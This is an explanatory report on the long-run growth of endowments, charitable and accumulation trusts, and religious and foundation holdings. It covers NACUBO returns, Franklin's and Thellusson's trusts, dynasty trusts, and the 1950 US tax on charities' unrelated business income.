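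Small funds kept over a third of their money in cash and bonds, while the largest kept 4%. Small funds were also more likely to pick individual securities, which was associated with returns about one percentage point a year lower. Organisations that managed their own money earned 0.4 percentage points a year less than those that hired advisers.

Much of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. Dahiya and Yermack's 60-40 mix returned about 8.6% a year, while Lo and colleagues' benchmark returned 6.7%, so the same fund looks nearly two points a year worse against the first. Risk adjustment probably explains much of the disagreement about size. A small charity that holds mostly cash earns very little, but a risk-adjusted comparison measures its return mainly against the return on cash, so it shows hardly any shortfall.

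How endowments compare with other investors also depends on the period. American shares returned 12% a year from 2009 to 2018, and a fund that held foreign shares and hedge funds had little chance of keeping up. In the 1980s and 1990s, a few rich universities could invest in private equity and venture capital before much other money arrived and pushed those strategies towards their capacity limits.

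Neither study is strong evidence about the typical university. Lo and colleagues report that higher education accounts for just over 3% of nonprofit endowments by number. Piketty and Chen relied on a voluntary survey by NACUBO, an association of university business officers, and universities with poor results may not take part. Universities in the survey averaged returns of 8.4% a year in the ten years to June 2019, close to the return on the 60-40 mix. The 4.20-point shortfall therefore mainly reflects small nonprofits other than universities.

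### Returns by size since 2010

The largest endowments have continued to earn higher returns than the smallest in the NACUBO survey. Inside Higher Ed reports that in the ten years to June 2019, endowments over $1 billion earned 9.0% a year and those of $25 million or less earned 7.7%. The classes in between all earned 8.2% to 8.5%, with almost no difference by size. In the ten years to June 2023, Inside Higher Ed reports, endowments over $5 billion earned 9.1% a year and those under $50 million earned 6.5%. Piketty found the same 2.6-point gap between endowments over $1 billion and the smallest ones in his data.

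A year later, the ten-year return of the largest endowments had fallen to 8.3%, compared with 6.8% for all endowments, according to Institutional Investor's *Performance of small and large endowments once again diverge*.

In a single year, an endowment's return depends mostly on which assets did well. Listed shares make up about 60% of the smallest endowments and 25% of the largest. When share prices rose strongly in the 2024 fiscal year, the smallest endowments earned 13% and the largest 9.1%. In fiscal 2025, the best and worst size classes differed by only 1.3 percentage points.

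NACUBO usually publishes its survey in February, so results for fiscal 2026, which ended in June, are still partial. The Bowdoin Orient's *Endowment reaches record $3.6 billion after 26 percent return* (2026) cites a median return of 16.2% among colleges that the investment firm Cambridge Associates tracks. Universal Asset Owners' *Largest University Endowments 2026* (2026) lists far higher returns for three of the richest universities, Stanford (31.7%), Harvard (27.1%) and Yale (26.3%), but only 10.3% for MIT.

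The University of North Carolina's investment fund had the highest return in the list, 37.8%, mostly from its stake in the rocket company SpaceX, which listed its shares in June. One holding can therefore change an endowment's return for the year by more than the long-run advantage that large endowments have over small ones.

### Returns, spending and gifts

NACUBO and Commonfund's *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* covers 657 institutions with $944.3 billion. Their endowments earned an average of 7.7% a year over the ten years to June 2025. In the last of those years the average institution spent 4.9% of its endowment, and gifts came to $14.0 billion, or about 1.5% of assets. If those rates were typical of the decade, the average endowment grew by

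7.7% − 4.9% + 1.5% = 4.3% a year.

Without gifts it would have grown by 2.8%, slightly less than inflation. Many universities intend roughly this result, since they aim to earn inflation plus about 5% and spend the 5%. Gifts in fiscal 2025 were much smaller than that year's investment gains, but they supplied about a third of the growth in this sum because spending uses up most of the return. Gifts also depend partly on returns. Dahiya and Yermack found that donors give more after an endowment beats the market.

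American households' net worth roughly doubled over the same decade, to about $176 trillion by the Federal Reserve's figures, or about 7% growth a year. An endowment that grew at 4.3% would have shrunk by nearly a quarter relative to household wealth. The main reason is that a university takes nearly 5% out of its endowment every year, far more than its tax exemption saves, while households pay for most of their spending from wages and can leave their investments to grow.

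The largest endowments grew faster than the average endowment, and they hold most of the money. Colleges4us (2026) reports that 30 endowments over $5 billion held 58.5% of the surveyed assets. According to CAIA, an association for investment professionals, 17 of the largest grew from $247 billion in 2016 to $426 billion in 2025, including gifts. That is 6.2% a year, still a little slower than household wealth grew.

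The totals also suggest that university endowments have not outgrown other owners. About 800 universities owned nearly $400 billion in 2010 by Piketty's count, which was roughly 0.7% of household wealth. The $944 billion in the 2025 survey is a little over 0.5%. The later survey covers fewer universities, but those it leaves out would have to hold about $290 billion to bring the share back to 0.7%.

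### Harvard since 1909

Harvard's endowment grew from a little over $20 million in 1909 to more than $120 million in 1933 and $68 billion in 2026. It grew about 7% a year over those 117 years, or roughly 4% after inflation. Universities in the early twentieth century generally spent their interest and dividends and kept the principal, so gifts probably supplied most of Harvard's growth before 1933.

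Gifts are now small compared with investment gains. The table shows each flow as a percentage of the endowment's value at the start of the fiscal year. The figures come from Harvard Magazine's *$tellar Swan Song* (2005), *Harvard’s Finances in a Challenging Year* (2024) and *Harvard’s Endowment, Donations Rise—but the University Runs a Deficit*.

| Fiscal year | Value at start | Investment return | Gifts | Spending | Value at end |
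|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $22.6 billion | 19.2% | 1.3% | 3.8% | $25.9 billion |
| 2024 | $50.7 billion | 9.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | $53.2 billion |
| 2025 | $53.2 billion | 11.9% | 0.8% | 4.7% | $56.9 billion |

Between June 2005 and June 2025, the endowment of the country's richest university grew by 4.0% a year, while American household wealth grew by about 5% a year. The endowment therefore shrank relative to household wealth. It made up part of the difference in fiscal 2026, when it grew by 19.5%.

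Harvard's endowment didn't keep its lead over the market. It earned 15.9% a year in the decade to 2004, four percentage points more than its market benchmarks, according to Harvard Magazine's *Endowment Performance* (2004). In the decade to 2016 it earned 5.7% a year, well below the 8% the university had planned on, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard endowment $37.1 billion on 8.1 percent return* (2017). Returns recovered to 11.4% a year in the nine years to 2026.

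If Harvard had kept earning 15.9% after 2004 and spent 4.7% a year, the endowment would have reached about $230 billion by 2026, even without gifts. Someone who assumed in 2004 that Harvard's advantage was permanent would have overestimated its 2026 wealth by a factor of more than three.

Yale's returns have been steadier. Yale earned 8.9% a year in the decade to 2010, while Harvard earned 7.0%, according to Harvard Magazine's *Yale endowment rises modestly* (2010). In the decade to 2026, Yale earned 11.7% a year.

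### The endowment tax

In 2017 Congress began taxing the investment income of some wealthy private universities at 1.4%. The July 2025 tax act kept that rate for universities with $500,000 to $749,999 of endowment per student, and raised it to 4% for those with $750,000 to $2 million and 8% for those with more. Colleges with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students are exempt whatever the size of their endowment, according to Higher Ed Dive. The new rates first apply to Harvard in fiscal 2027.

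The tax covers interest, dividends and profits on assets the university has sold. If a university earned 7% a year and sold enough each year to realise all of it, an 8% tax would lower its growth by 0.56 percentage points a year, compared with 0.1 points at the old rate. If it held the same share portfolio for 30 years and sold only at the end, the tax would lower growth by about 0.3 points a year. A top-bracket household that did the same would lose 1.0 points a year. Even the most heavily taxed universities therefore keep more than half of their advantage over that household.

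Harvard expects to pay about $300 million a year in tax, or 0.44% of its endowment. The bill could be much larger in a good year. Blonigen and Lee (2026), in *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return*, report that Harvard's tax on its endowment's investment income was nearly $181 million for fiscal 2026, when the rate was still 1.4%. That implies about $13 billion of taxable income. At 8%, the tax would have been just over $1 billion, or 1.8% of the endowment's value at the start of the year.

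Harvard has begun to record the tax it will owe when it sells assets that have gained value. Its recorded tax liability rose from $317 million to $1.9 billion in fiscal 2026. This increase probably explains much of why the endowment grew by only 19.5% that year after earning 27.1% and paying out about 4.6%. Household wealth statistics don't deduct such future taxes, so households look slightly richer in the comparison.

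The tax slows an endowment's growth less if the university cuts its spending. A tax that slowed growth by half a percentage point a year would leave an endowment about 22% smaller after 50 years. But Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026) reports that Harvard froze its endowment distribution for fiscal 2027 to pay the tax. If a university cuts its payout by the full amount of the tax, its endowment grows as fast as before, and its students and researchers bear the cost.

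## What happens when a trust is left to accumulate for generations?

Universities spend nearly 5% of their endowments each year, which is the main reason most endowments have grown more slowly than household wealth. The founder of an accumulation trust tells the trustees, who hold and manage the assets for someone else's benefit, to reinvest the income instead of paying it out. A trust that grew 5% a year would double about every 14 years. The most famous attempts either grew far less than people expected or were stopped by a court.

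### Franklin's two bequests

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, in trusts that were to last 200 years. *The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) reprints the terms. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the loan each year, and the managers would lend out the repayments and interest again.

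Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after 100 years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century. He expected that remainder to grow to £4,061,000, which the city and state would share.

| Date | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| 1836–37 | $24,300 | at most $23,600 |
| About 1890 | $391,000 | about $100,000 |
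| Left after the first payout | $102,000 (1894) | $39,000 (1907) |
| 1990–91 | nearly $5 million | about $2 million |

Philadelphia's managers were bad at collecting debts. *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* reprints an 1837 report in which a city council committee found that 112 borrowers still owed the fund money. Nineteen had never paid any principal or interest, in some cases for decades, and 58 of the loans might have been too old to enforce. The fund would have held $23,627 if everyone had paid, but the committee thought there was no hope of that. With compound interest, the fund should have held nearly $40,000.

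Boston's fund was hardly larger at the time, but over nine tenths of it was deposited with an insurance company that paid about 5⅓% a year. Boston had almost stopped making the loans Franklin wanted. Apprenticeships were disappearing, and applicants struggled to find guarantors. Guarantors had had to repay at least 50 of the 91 loans made since 1811. The city made its last loan in 1886, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960).

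Boston's fund held just over $391,000 on its hundredth anniversary in 1891, after growing by 5.2% a year since 1836, according to *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*. Philadelphia's held only about $100,000 in 1890. HistoryNet reports that officials there had diverted large sums to cover the city's debts. Over the whole first century, Boston's fund grew by about 4.6% a year and Philadelphia's by about 3.2%. That difference of 1.4 percentage points left Boston with nearly four times as much.

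The first payout then took about three quarters of each fund. If Boston had left that money invested at the returns it later earned, it would have finished with about $21 million instead of $5 million. Philadelphia paid out $133,076 of its $172,350 in 1907, according to *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. The remainder grew by nearly 5% a year, compared with about 4% in Boston, so Boston's larger final balance came entirely from its lead in the first century.

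Boston kept most of its money with the insurance company until 1931 and then bought a mix of securities. Its fund roughly tripled between 1959 and 1991, while American consumer prices rose nearly fivefold.

Together the two funds held $6.5 million in 1991, compared with the $36 million Franklin had forecast, according to *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995). The funds earned a little under one percentage point a year less than he expected, which was enough to cause that shortfall over 200 years.

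Franklin's descendants sued for the money in 1890 and lost. In *Franklin's Estate*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania accepted for the sake of argument that the accumulation was illegal, but said it didn't follow that the money belonged to the family. The trusts therefore ran until the date Franklin had set. Nealon (1993) reported in the Boston Globe that the Massachusetts court had awarded Boston's balance to the city and state. The legislature later gave it to a technical school founded with the first payout.

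### The Thellusson will

Peter Thellusson, one of the richest merchant bankers in England, died in 1797 and left about £600,000 in trust. The trustees were to reinvest the income in land until all his sons, grandsons and any of their children born or conceived before his death were dead. They would then divide the estate among the eldest male descendants of his three sons. Nobody alive when he died could inherit the accumulated fortune.

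The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) quotes a court report's forecast that Thellusson's trust would reach over £19 million if the last survivor lived another 70 years and the trust earned 5%. The sum was alarming when a large government loan from the Bank of England, in 1790, had been only £500,000. Land also brought political power, and one of Thellusson's sons had already bought a seat in the House of Commons. Lord Hawkesbury told Parliament that one person might come to own "too great a mass of property", which would endanger the state.

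Thellusson's family challenged his will and lost, because it complied with the rule against perpetuities. Under this rule, an interest in property must pass to a definite owner within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. Lord Loughborough, the judge who first upheld the will, thought it unkind but lawful. He then introduced the bill that became the Accumulations Act 1800.

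The act let a trust accumulate income only during the founder's lifetime, for 21 years after the founder's death, or while certain beneficiaries were children. At 5% a year, money grows to 2.8 times its starting value in 21 years and 30 times in 70 years. The act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust.

That trust barely grew anyway. The last of the nine people whose lifetimes set its length died in 1856, and one historian put the estate's value at little more than £500,000 in 1859. At 5% a year, it would have grown to about £11 million in 60 years.

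The forecast return was too high for an estate that would mostly be land. Lord Brougham, then Lord Chancellor, said in 1831 that the estate had brought in nearly £20,000 a year at Thellusson's death, or 3.3% of its value. If the trustees had reinvested all of that income at the same rate, the trust would have reached a little over £4 million. But 33 years after his death, its annual income was only about £22,000.

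Legal and management costs seem to have used up much of the money. The Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts, would take over the running of a whole estate to settle one doubtful point. Brougham joked that Chancery had provided well "for the prevention of an accumulation".

Thellusson's sons also took a share of the trust's income, collecting its rents for 5% of the gross amount, according to *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)* (Seymour and Haggerty, 2010). One son ignored the surveyors and demanded very high rents, with bad results, and another spent extravagantly on buildings and repairs. The trustees bought most of their land between 1804 and 1818, when wartime food prices had made farmland expensive.

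The final figure of £500,000 may be too low. One of the two heirs received estates that yielded £16,000 to £17,000 a year, and those alone could have been worth nearly that much at the usual price of English land. But even if the whole trust was worth £1 million, it had grown by less than 1% a year. The two heirs then divided it, and one used part of his share to build a new country house.

England no longer has most of the restrictions from 1800. The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* lets new private trusts last 125 years and accumulate income throughout. Charities can generally still accumulate income for only 21 years.

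### The Holdeen trusts

American judges also feared accumulation. In *Hillyard v. Miller* (1849), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered the will of a man who, like Franklin, had left money for loans to tradesmen and farmers, but whose trust had no end date. The court struck it down because endless accumulation "would ultimately draw into its vortex all the property in the state". The judges conceded that this wouldn't happen in practice, because people would find such a trust intolerable long before then.

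A century later, a New York lawyer named Jonathan Holdeen wanted to show that accumulation could replace taxes. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Trust of Holdeen* (1979) describes five trusts he set up between 1945 and 1955 to last from 500 to 1,000 years. When they ended, Pennsylvania would receive the money and pay for public services from the income. Holdeen put in what the court called "comparatively modest sums", and by one estimate they had grown to more than $12 million in total.

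The table shows what $1 million could become in today's money if a trust reinvested everything. It assumes that everyone else's wealth starts at $176 trillion, the current total for American households, and grows by 2% a year after inflation.

| Yearly return after inflation | $1 million after 500 years | Share of all wealth after 500 years | Share after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.6 trillion | under 0.0001% | 0.01% |
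| 4% | $330 trillion | 0.01% | 61% |
| 5% | $39,000 trillion | 1.1% | over 99.9% |

At 5%, the trust would own over 200 times as much after 500 years as all American households own today. But everyone else would also be much richer by then, so its share would be only about 1%. If it could keep earning three percentage points more than the growth rate of everyone else's wealth, it would own nearly everything within the next 500 years.

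Holdeen's trusts would have grown much more slowly than this. In the first 500-year trust, the share of income paid to a church organisation, the Unitarian Universalist Association, rose by one five-hundredth each year, so the trust would reinvest a smaller share of its income each year and none by the end. If its whole 5% return counted as income, $1 million would grow to about $220 billion.

A 1,000-year trust with the same kind of schedule would grow faster than other people's wealth for about 600 years, until it was paying out 60% of its income. Its share of all wealth would peak at less than 0.01%. Even if it had started with $12 million, its share would peak below 0.1%.

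Pennsylvania's courts still objected to the length of the accumulation. American law generally exempts charitable trusts from the rule against perpetuities, but many states allow them to accumulate income only for a reasonable time. Pennsylvania had rejected a 400-year accumulation in an earlier case. A lower court found that Holdeen's accumulations were also unreasonable and had been void from the start, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 1979.

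The state, which was supposed to benefit in the end, argued unsuccessfully that the ruling should apply only to future income. Holdeen had expected that judges might reject his plan, so he had directed that any income the trusts couldn't legally accumulate should go to the church organisation, which received all the accumulated income as well as the future income.

The ruling ended the compounding by requiring the trustees to pay out all the income. The trusts kept their principal invested, whereas some governments confiscated church land. After the ruling, the trusts could grow only if their assets rose in price.

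### Modern dynasty trusts

A dynasty trust holds a family's wealth for many generations, sometimes with no end date. It usually lets the trustees pay money to descendants, but its main purpose is to avoid the estate tax, which can slow the growth of a fully taxed family's wealth by about 1.7 percentage points a year.

If a parent leaves money in a suitable trust, the children can benefit from it without owning it, so their deaths don't trigger the estate tax. In 1986 Congress created today's generation-skipping transfer tax, which generally applies the top estate tax rate when such money passes to grandchildren or later generations. Congress also gave each donor an exemption.

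This exemption now equals the estate tax exclusion, so in 2026 a married couple can put $30 million into a trust and apply both exemptions. All later growth is exempt too. Cronan's *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* points out that a trust can become much larger than the limit suggests, because the couple can also use the money to buy life insurance that pays out to the trust.

Congress set no limit on how long the exemption lasts. In most states, the rule against perpetuities would have ended such trusts after about a century. But states wanted the business that trusts bring to banks and lawyers, and Cronan reports that nearly two thirds of American jurisdictions have weakened or repealed the rule.

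The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach tested whether this attracted money. In *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), they compared the trust assets that banks and other institutional trustees reported in each state from 1985 to 2003, before and after states changed their laws. Repealing the rule raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20%. They estimated that around $100 billion had moved. Repeal led to no clear increase in states that taxed the income of trusts set up by outsiders.

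*Perpetuities or Taxes?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2006) found no sign that states gained trust business by abolishing the rule before the 1986 tax existed. So the tax exemption, rather than a wish to control descendants, seems to explain most of the demand for perpetual trusts. But much of the $100 billion was existing wealth that had moved, so the figure doesn't show how much faster these trusts grow.

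South Dakota, one of the most popular states for such trusts, had over $367 billion in trust assets at the end of 2020, about 0.3% of American household wealth. This total includes trusts of every kind, so dynasty trusts held less. But the exemption allows far more. If 100,000 couples each put in $30 million, their trusts would start with $3 trillion, or 1.7% of current household wealth.

How quickly that share would change depends mostly on how much the families spend. Suppose a trust starts with $30 million in American stocks that return 7% a year, pays 23.8% tax on the dividends and never sells. The table compares it with a family that owns the same stocks outright and loses 40% to estate tax after 30, 60 and 90 years. Values are in today's money, assuming 2.5% inflation.

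| Spending each year | Trust after 90 years | Family that pays estate tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.1 billion | $230 million |
| 3% of wealth | $81 million | $17 million |

The trust ends up 4.6 times as large either way. This is an upper limit on its advantage, because heirs who own the shares outright have estate tax exclusions of their own. Their shares also get the step-up in purchase price at each death, which a trust's shares usually don't, so a trust that sold everything could lose up to 23.8% to capital gains tax.

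If household wealth grows by 2% a year after inflation, the trust would need about $178 million after 90 years to keep its original share. A family that spends 3% a year would have less than half of that, even though it had paid no estate tax.

The number of beneficiaries also grows. If the couple has two children and each descendant also has two, there will be eight great-grandchildren. An equal split of the $81 million would give each about $10 million, a third of what the couple put in.

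## Have tax-exempt institutions ever come to own much of an economy?

Religious institutions have owned a noticeable share of a country's wealth, though the accumulation trusts of Franklin, Thellusson and Holdeen never did. The medieval English Church held somewhere between a quarter and a third of the country's land. Most of it came from gifts, and the Church's share barely rose in the four and a half centuries before Henry VIII seized the monasteries.

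### The English Church

By 1535 monasteries, cathedrals and parish churches together owned about a third of the land in England and Wales, according to *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015). That may be a little high, because the same paper reports that the Church and the Crown combined held 25% to 35% in 1436. Estimates for the monasteries alone run from a twentieth to a sixth, according to *God and Mammon* (Peyton, 2025).

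The monasteries' income was about £162,000 a year, equal to 11% of English farm output. About a fifth of this income came from tithes, a compulsory payment of a tenth of farm produce, which monasteries also collected on land they didn't own. But rent is only part of what land produces, so the monasteries could have owned more than 11% of the land.

Rich families supplied most of this land. A patron gave a monastery some of the family's estates, and the monks prayed for the patron's soul. England had about 35 monasteries just before the Norman Conquest in 1066, and patrons founded about 600 more over the next century.

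The Church's main privilege was that it never died. When an ordinary landholder died, the heir paid a fee to their lord, often the king. If the heir was a child, the lord could take the land's income until the child grew up, and if there was no heir, the lord got the land back. Monasteries avoided all of these losses. Suppose a family lost two years' income this way every 30 years, on land worth 20 years' income. That would be 10% of the land's value each time, or about 0.35 percentage points a year.

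The king lost revenue whenever someone gave land to the Church, so Edward I banned such gifts in the Statutes of Mortmain ("dead hand") of 1279 and 1290. The Crown then sold licences to donors who wanted an exception, so the ban worked partly as a tax. The Crown didn't enforce the statutes rigorously until the late fourteenth century, but Heldring and colleagues find that new monasteries became much rarer after 1300.

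Historians generally estimate that the Church held about a quarter of English land, by value, in 1086. If it held a third by 1535, its holdings had grown less than 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, even counting all the land it was given. Had they grown one point a year faster, the Church would have held about 97% of the land by 1535.

The Church spent its income, so its wealth didn't compound. Monasteries spent about half their income on food and drink, and the monks of Durham each drank an average of a gallon of ale and a pint of wine a day. Monasteries employed about four servants for each monk, and gave between 2.5% and 7% of their income to the poor.

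Henry VIII closed all the monasteries between 1536 and 1540. He had religious and political reasons, since many monks had opposed his divorce, but he also needed money. War in the 1540s cost about £2 million, and by 1547 the Crown had sold two thirds of the monastic land, mostly at 20 times its yearly income. The share of land held by the Church and the Crown together fell to between 5% and 10% by 1688. The share held by the gentry, the landowners just below the aristocracy, rose from a quarter to nearly half.

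Some of the buyers' families kept their gains for generations. Peyton traced surnames through tax records in Devon, comparing families who bought monastic land with others who had been equally rich. The buyers' surnames were still associated with more wealth three centuries later.

### Ottoman endowments

A waqf is a permanent endowment under Islamic law. The founder dedicates property, such as shops, a bathhouse or farmland, and its income supports a mosque, a school, a soup kitchen or the founder's descendants.

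Estimates of how much land these endowments held differ widely. Timur Kuran's *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001) cites an estimate that they held three quarters of Turkey's arable land when the republic began in 1923. But the historian Halil İnalcık calculated that the Ottoman state owned about 87% of the land in 1528, which left at most 13% for endowments and private owners together. Sultans often assigned the taxes from state land to an endowment, and the higher estimate may include this land. In Egypt, endowments held roughly an eighth of the farmland in the early twentieth century.

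Some endowments paid no tax, but Kuran argues that their most valuable privilege was protection from seizure. A sultan could confiscate an official's fortune, but was much more reluctant to take property dedicated to God. An official could therefore endow some buildings, become their paid manager and name a son as his successor. This also kept the property together, whereas Islamic inheritance law would have divided it among many relatives.

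Founders usually specified in the deed how to spend the income, so the system grew mainly because people kept founding new endowments. Cash endowments were among the exceptions. They lent money at interest and could add some of the proceeds to their capital, but even they tended not to last. The economic historian Murat Çizakça studied those in the city of Bursa from 1555 to 1823 and found that only about a fifth survived for more than a century.

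Protection from seizure also had limits. Sultan Mehmed II took over many endowments in the 1470s to pay for his army, though his son returned much of the property. In 1826 Mahmud II created a ministry that gradually took control of the largest endowments and their revenue. Egypt abolished family endowments in 1952.

### Buddhist monasteries in Tang China

No reliable figure exists for how much land Buddhist monasteries owned under the Tang dynasty, which ruled China from 618 to 907. One official complained in 711 that Buddhists held seven or eight tenths of the empire's wealth. When Emperor Wuzong dissolved most monasteries in 845, he claimed in his edict to have recovered tens of millions of *qing* (a little over five hectares each) of good land, but a century earlier the government had counted only about 14 million *qing* in the whole empire.

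The edict's count of people is more believable. The edict returned 260,500 monks and nuns to ordinary life, freed 150,000 slaves, and put both groups on the tax rolls. Under an earlier system of land allotment, a monk was entitled to about 1.6 hectares. If every monk and nun expelled in 845 had held that much, their land would have totaled about 0.5% of the land in the earlier count. Large monasteries had far more than their allotments, so the true share was probably higher, but still far below seven tenths.

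Monks and nuns were exempt from the taxes and unpaid labour that the state demanded from other adults. The exemption encouraged gifts to monasteries, some of them only nominal. A rich family could avoid tax by putting its estate in a monastery's name while keeping control of it.

Chinese monasteries also seem to have reinvested more than English ones. Jacques Gernet's *Buddhism in Chinese Society* (1956) describes how they ran flour mills and oil presses and lent grain and money at interest. One monastery in the capital had an "Inexhaustible Treasury" that lent out donations until an emperor closed it early in the eighth century. The records don't show how much of the monasteries' land came from these profits. Wuzong died in 846, and his successor let monasteries reopen.

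### Danish industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a non-profit body that controls a business and has no owners of its own. In Denmark, foundations control the drug company Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. Foundation-controlled companies account for between half and about 70% of the value of the Danish stock market, according to estimates from the past decade.

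Foundations own much less than they control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of the shares, because the foundation's shares carry extra votes. Outside investors receive most of the dividends and price gains.

Novo Nordisk also accounts for much of the total. In 2023, its weight-loss drugs made it worth more than Denmark's yearly economic output, and roughly half or more of the Danish stock market. If foundations controlled 70% of the market and Novo Nordisk made up 50%, foundations would control 40% of the rest. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's own shares in the company would be worth only 14% of the market.

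Novo Nordisk's share price fell by about two thirds between mid-2024 and late 2025. In the example, that fall would lower the foundations' controlled share from 70% to 55% even if no foundation sold anything.

Danish foundations can deduct their charitable grants from taxable income, and they pay no tax on dividends from companies in which they own at least 10%. Founders donated the original shares, and most of the growth since then has come from the companies' success. The Danish government supervises these foundations under a special law, but hasn't tried to break them up.

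### The law school that owned a macaroni company

Unlike land, a business can grow by reinvesting its profits. An untaxed business that could expand faster than its taxed rivals might eventually take over its industry. Americans worried about this in the 1940s, when universities began buying companies.

American charities could then own untaxed businesses because courts considered where the profits went, not how the business earned them. Sharpe (1996), in *Unfair Business Competition and the Tax on Income Destined for Charity*, traces this rule to a 1924 Supreme Court decision about a religious order that sold wine and chocolate. In 1938 another court exempted a beach business with 3,000 bath houses because its profits went to destitute women and children.

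In 1947, supporters of New York University's law school formed a company to buy C. F. Mueller, one of the country's largest makers of noodles and macaroni. They borrowed $3.55 million from an insurance company and paid about $3.5 million for the business, so the purchase needed almost no money from the university. The new company's charter required it to pay its profits only to the university, for the law school.

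Mueller had made $962,000 in taxable profit the year before. At that rate, ignoring interest, it could repay the loan in a little under four years without tax, compared with about six years at the 38% corporate tax rate of the time.

The tax authorities argued that a macaroni company wasn't a charity, and the Tax Court agreed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed that decision in *C. F. Mueller Co. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1951) because the company existed only to support a law school. By then Congress had changed the law for later years.

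The university sold Mueller in 1976 for $115 million, 33 times the purchase price, or about 13% growth a year. The exemption explains little of this, because the company had paid tax on its profits for 26 of the years between the purchase and the sale. Its profit grew by only 6.6% a year, to $6.1 million. Much of the gain came from the buyer in 1976 paying about 19 times the company's yearly pre-tax profit, when the university's supporters had paid less than four times.

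Other colleges used borrowed money to buy property. Union College in New York State bought seven department store buildings for $16.75 million, all of it borrowed, and leased them back to the seller. A college trustee told senators that almost all the rent would go to the lenders for 30 years, after which the college would own buildings worth at least $5 million. Borrowing on this scale lets an exempt institution buy far more than it could with its gifts and savings alone.

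### The tax of 1950

One congressman warned that universities would eventually own the producers of "all the noodles produced in this country". In the Revenue Act of 1950, Congress began applying ordinary corporate tax rates to charities' profits from businesses unrelated to their charitable work. It also taxed separate companies that charities owned, such as Mueller, even if all their profits went to charity.

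Congress let charities keep most of their investment income tax-free, including dividends, interest and capital gains. A university could still own a whole company. The company would pay corporate tax, but the university would owe nothing on the dividends it received or on the profit from selling the company.

Rent generally stayed exempt too, but Congress taxed part of the rent from long leases on property bought with borrowed money. If a college had borrowed $200,000 of a $500,000 purchase price, two fifths of the rent was taxable, and that fraction fell as the college repaid the loan. Churches were exempt from the new tax until 1969.

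A charity's business counts as related only if the activity itself, and not just the money it earns, helps the charity's mission. In *United States v. American College of Physicians* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that a doctors' association owed tax on its medical journal's advertising profits. The advertisements contained some useful information, but the association hadn't chosen them to educate its readers.

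### When does an untaxed business have an advantage?

Sharpe compares two ice cream makers, one owned by a university and one by ordinary investors. Each earns $100 in profit before tax. At a 35% tax rate, the investors' company keeps $65, while the university's company, which is exempt, keeps all $100. The exempt company could spend the extra $35 on a better factory, advertising or lower prices.

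This matters a lot if both companies reinvest everything. Suppose each earns 10% a year on its capital before tax. The exempt company grows by 10% a year and the taxed one by 6.5%. If they start at the same size, the exempt company is 1.9 times as large after 20 years.

The advantage disappears if the exempt company pays its extra profit to the university and the university spends it on teaching.

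| Exempt company pays the university | Taxed company pays its shareholders | Exempt company keeps | Taxed company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $100 | $65 |
| $35 | $0 | $65 | $65 |
| $35 | $15 | $65 | $50 |
| $50 | $15 | $50 | $50 |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | $65 |

If the exempt company pays out all its profit, its taxed rival can expand faster. The university is still $35 better off than a taxed owner would be, but the ice cream company is not. The university could restore the company's advantage by lending the money back or investing it as new capital, so Sharpe proposes letting such companies pay the university instead of the government only if the law bars the university from returning the money.

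In 1950 nobody had measured how much profit these companies were reinvesting. The beach business had passed all its surplus to its charity, and universities usually want money to spend.

### Objections to the unfair-competition argument

Several legal scholars doubted that exempt companies would drive out taxed ones, even if the exempt companies kept their profits. William Klein, whose 1972 article Sharpe summarises, called the fear behind the 1950 law a "paranoid delusion". He argued that exemption gives a company no reason to behave differently. A tax on profit doesn't change which price earns the most, so a company that charges $2 for macaroni when taxed should also charge $2 when exempt. Investors also can't move their money from taxed companies to the exempt one, because its profits belong to a charity.

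This argument is stronger for prices than for growth. If a company can't easily raise outside money, an extra $35 of retained profit may help it pay for a factory that its rival can't afford. A rival that can easily borrow or sell new shares could build the same factory.

Boris Bittker and George Rahdert argued in 1976 that Congress had also overestimated the loss of tax revenue. When a university buys a company, the previous owners receive cash, which they will probably invest in something taxable. The university gives up shares or bonds whose income was already tax-free. The two sides have mostly swapped assets, so exempt owners hold about as much of the economy as before. The argument is less convincing when the university borrows the whole price, as Mueller's buyers did, because it doesn't give up any investments.

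They also questioned the line Congress drew between businesses and investments. Nobody worried that universities would lend out their endowments at below-market rates and drive other lenders out of business, so it was odd to expect universities to drive out other macaroni makers by cutting prices.

Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1982 that exempt companies hurt taxed ones only in some circumstances. If many charities enter one industry, they can push down prices and profits. Taxed companies then lose the most if they didn't expect the competition and can't easily move their money elsewhere. If charities spread their money over many industries, they hardly affect any of them. Rose-Ackerman concluded that the 1950 tax could make the problem worse, because it pushes charities' businesses into the few fields that count as related to their work. Sharpe replies that Congress deliberately accepted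 this competition to support charitable work.

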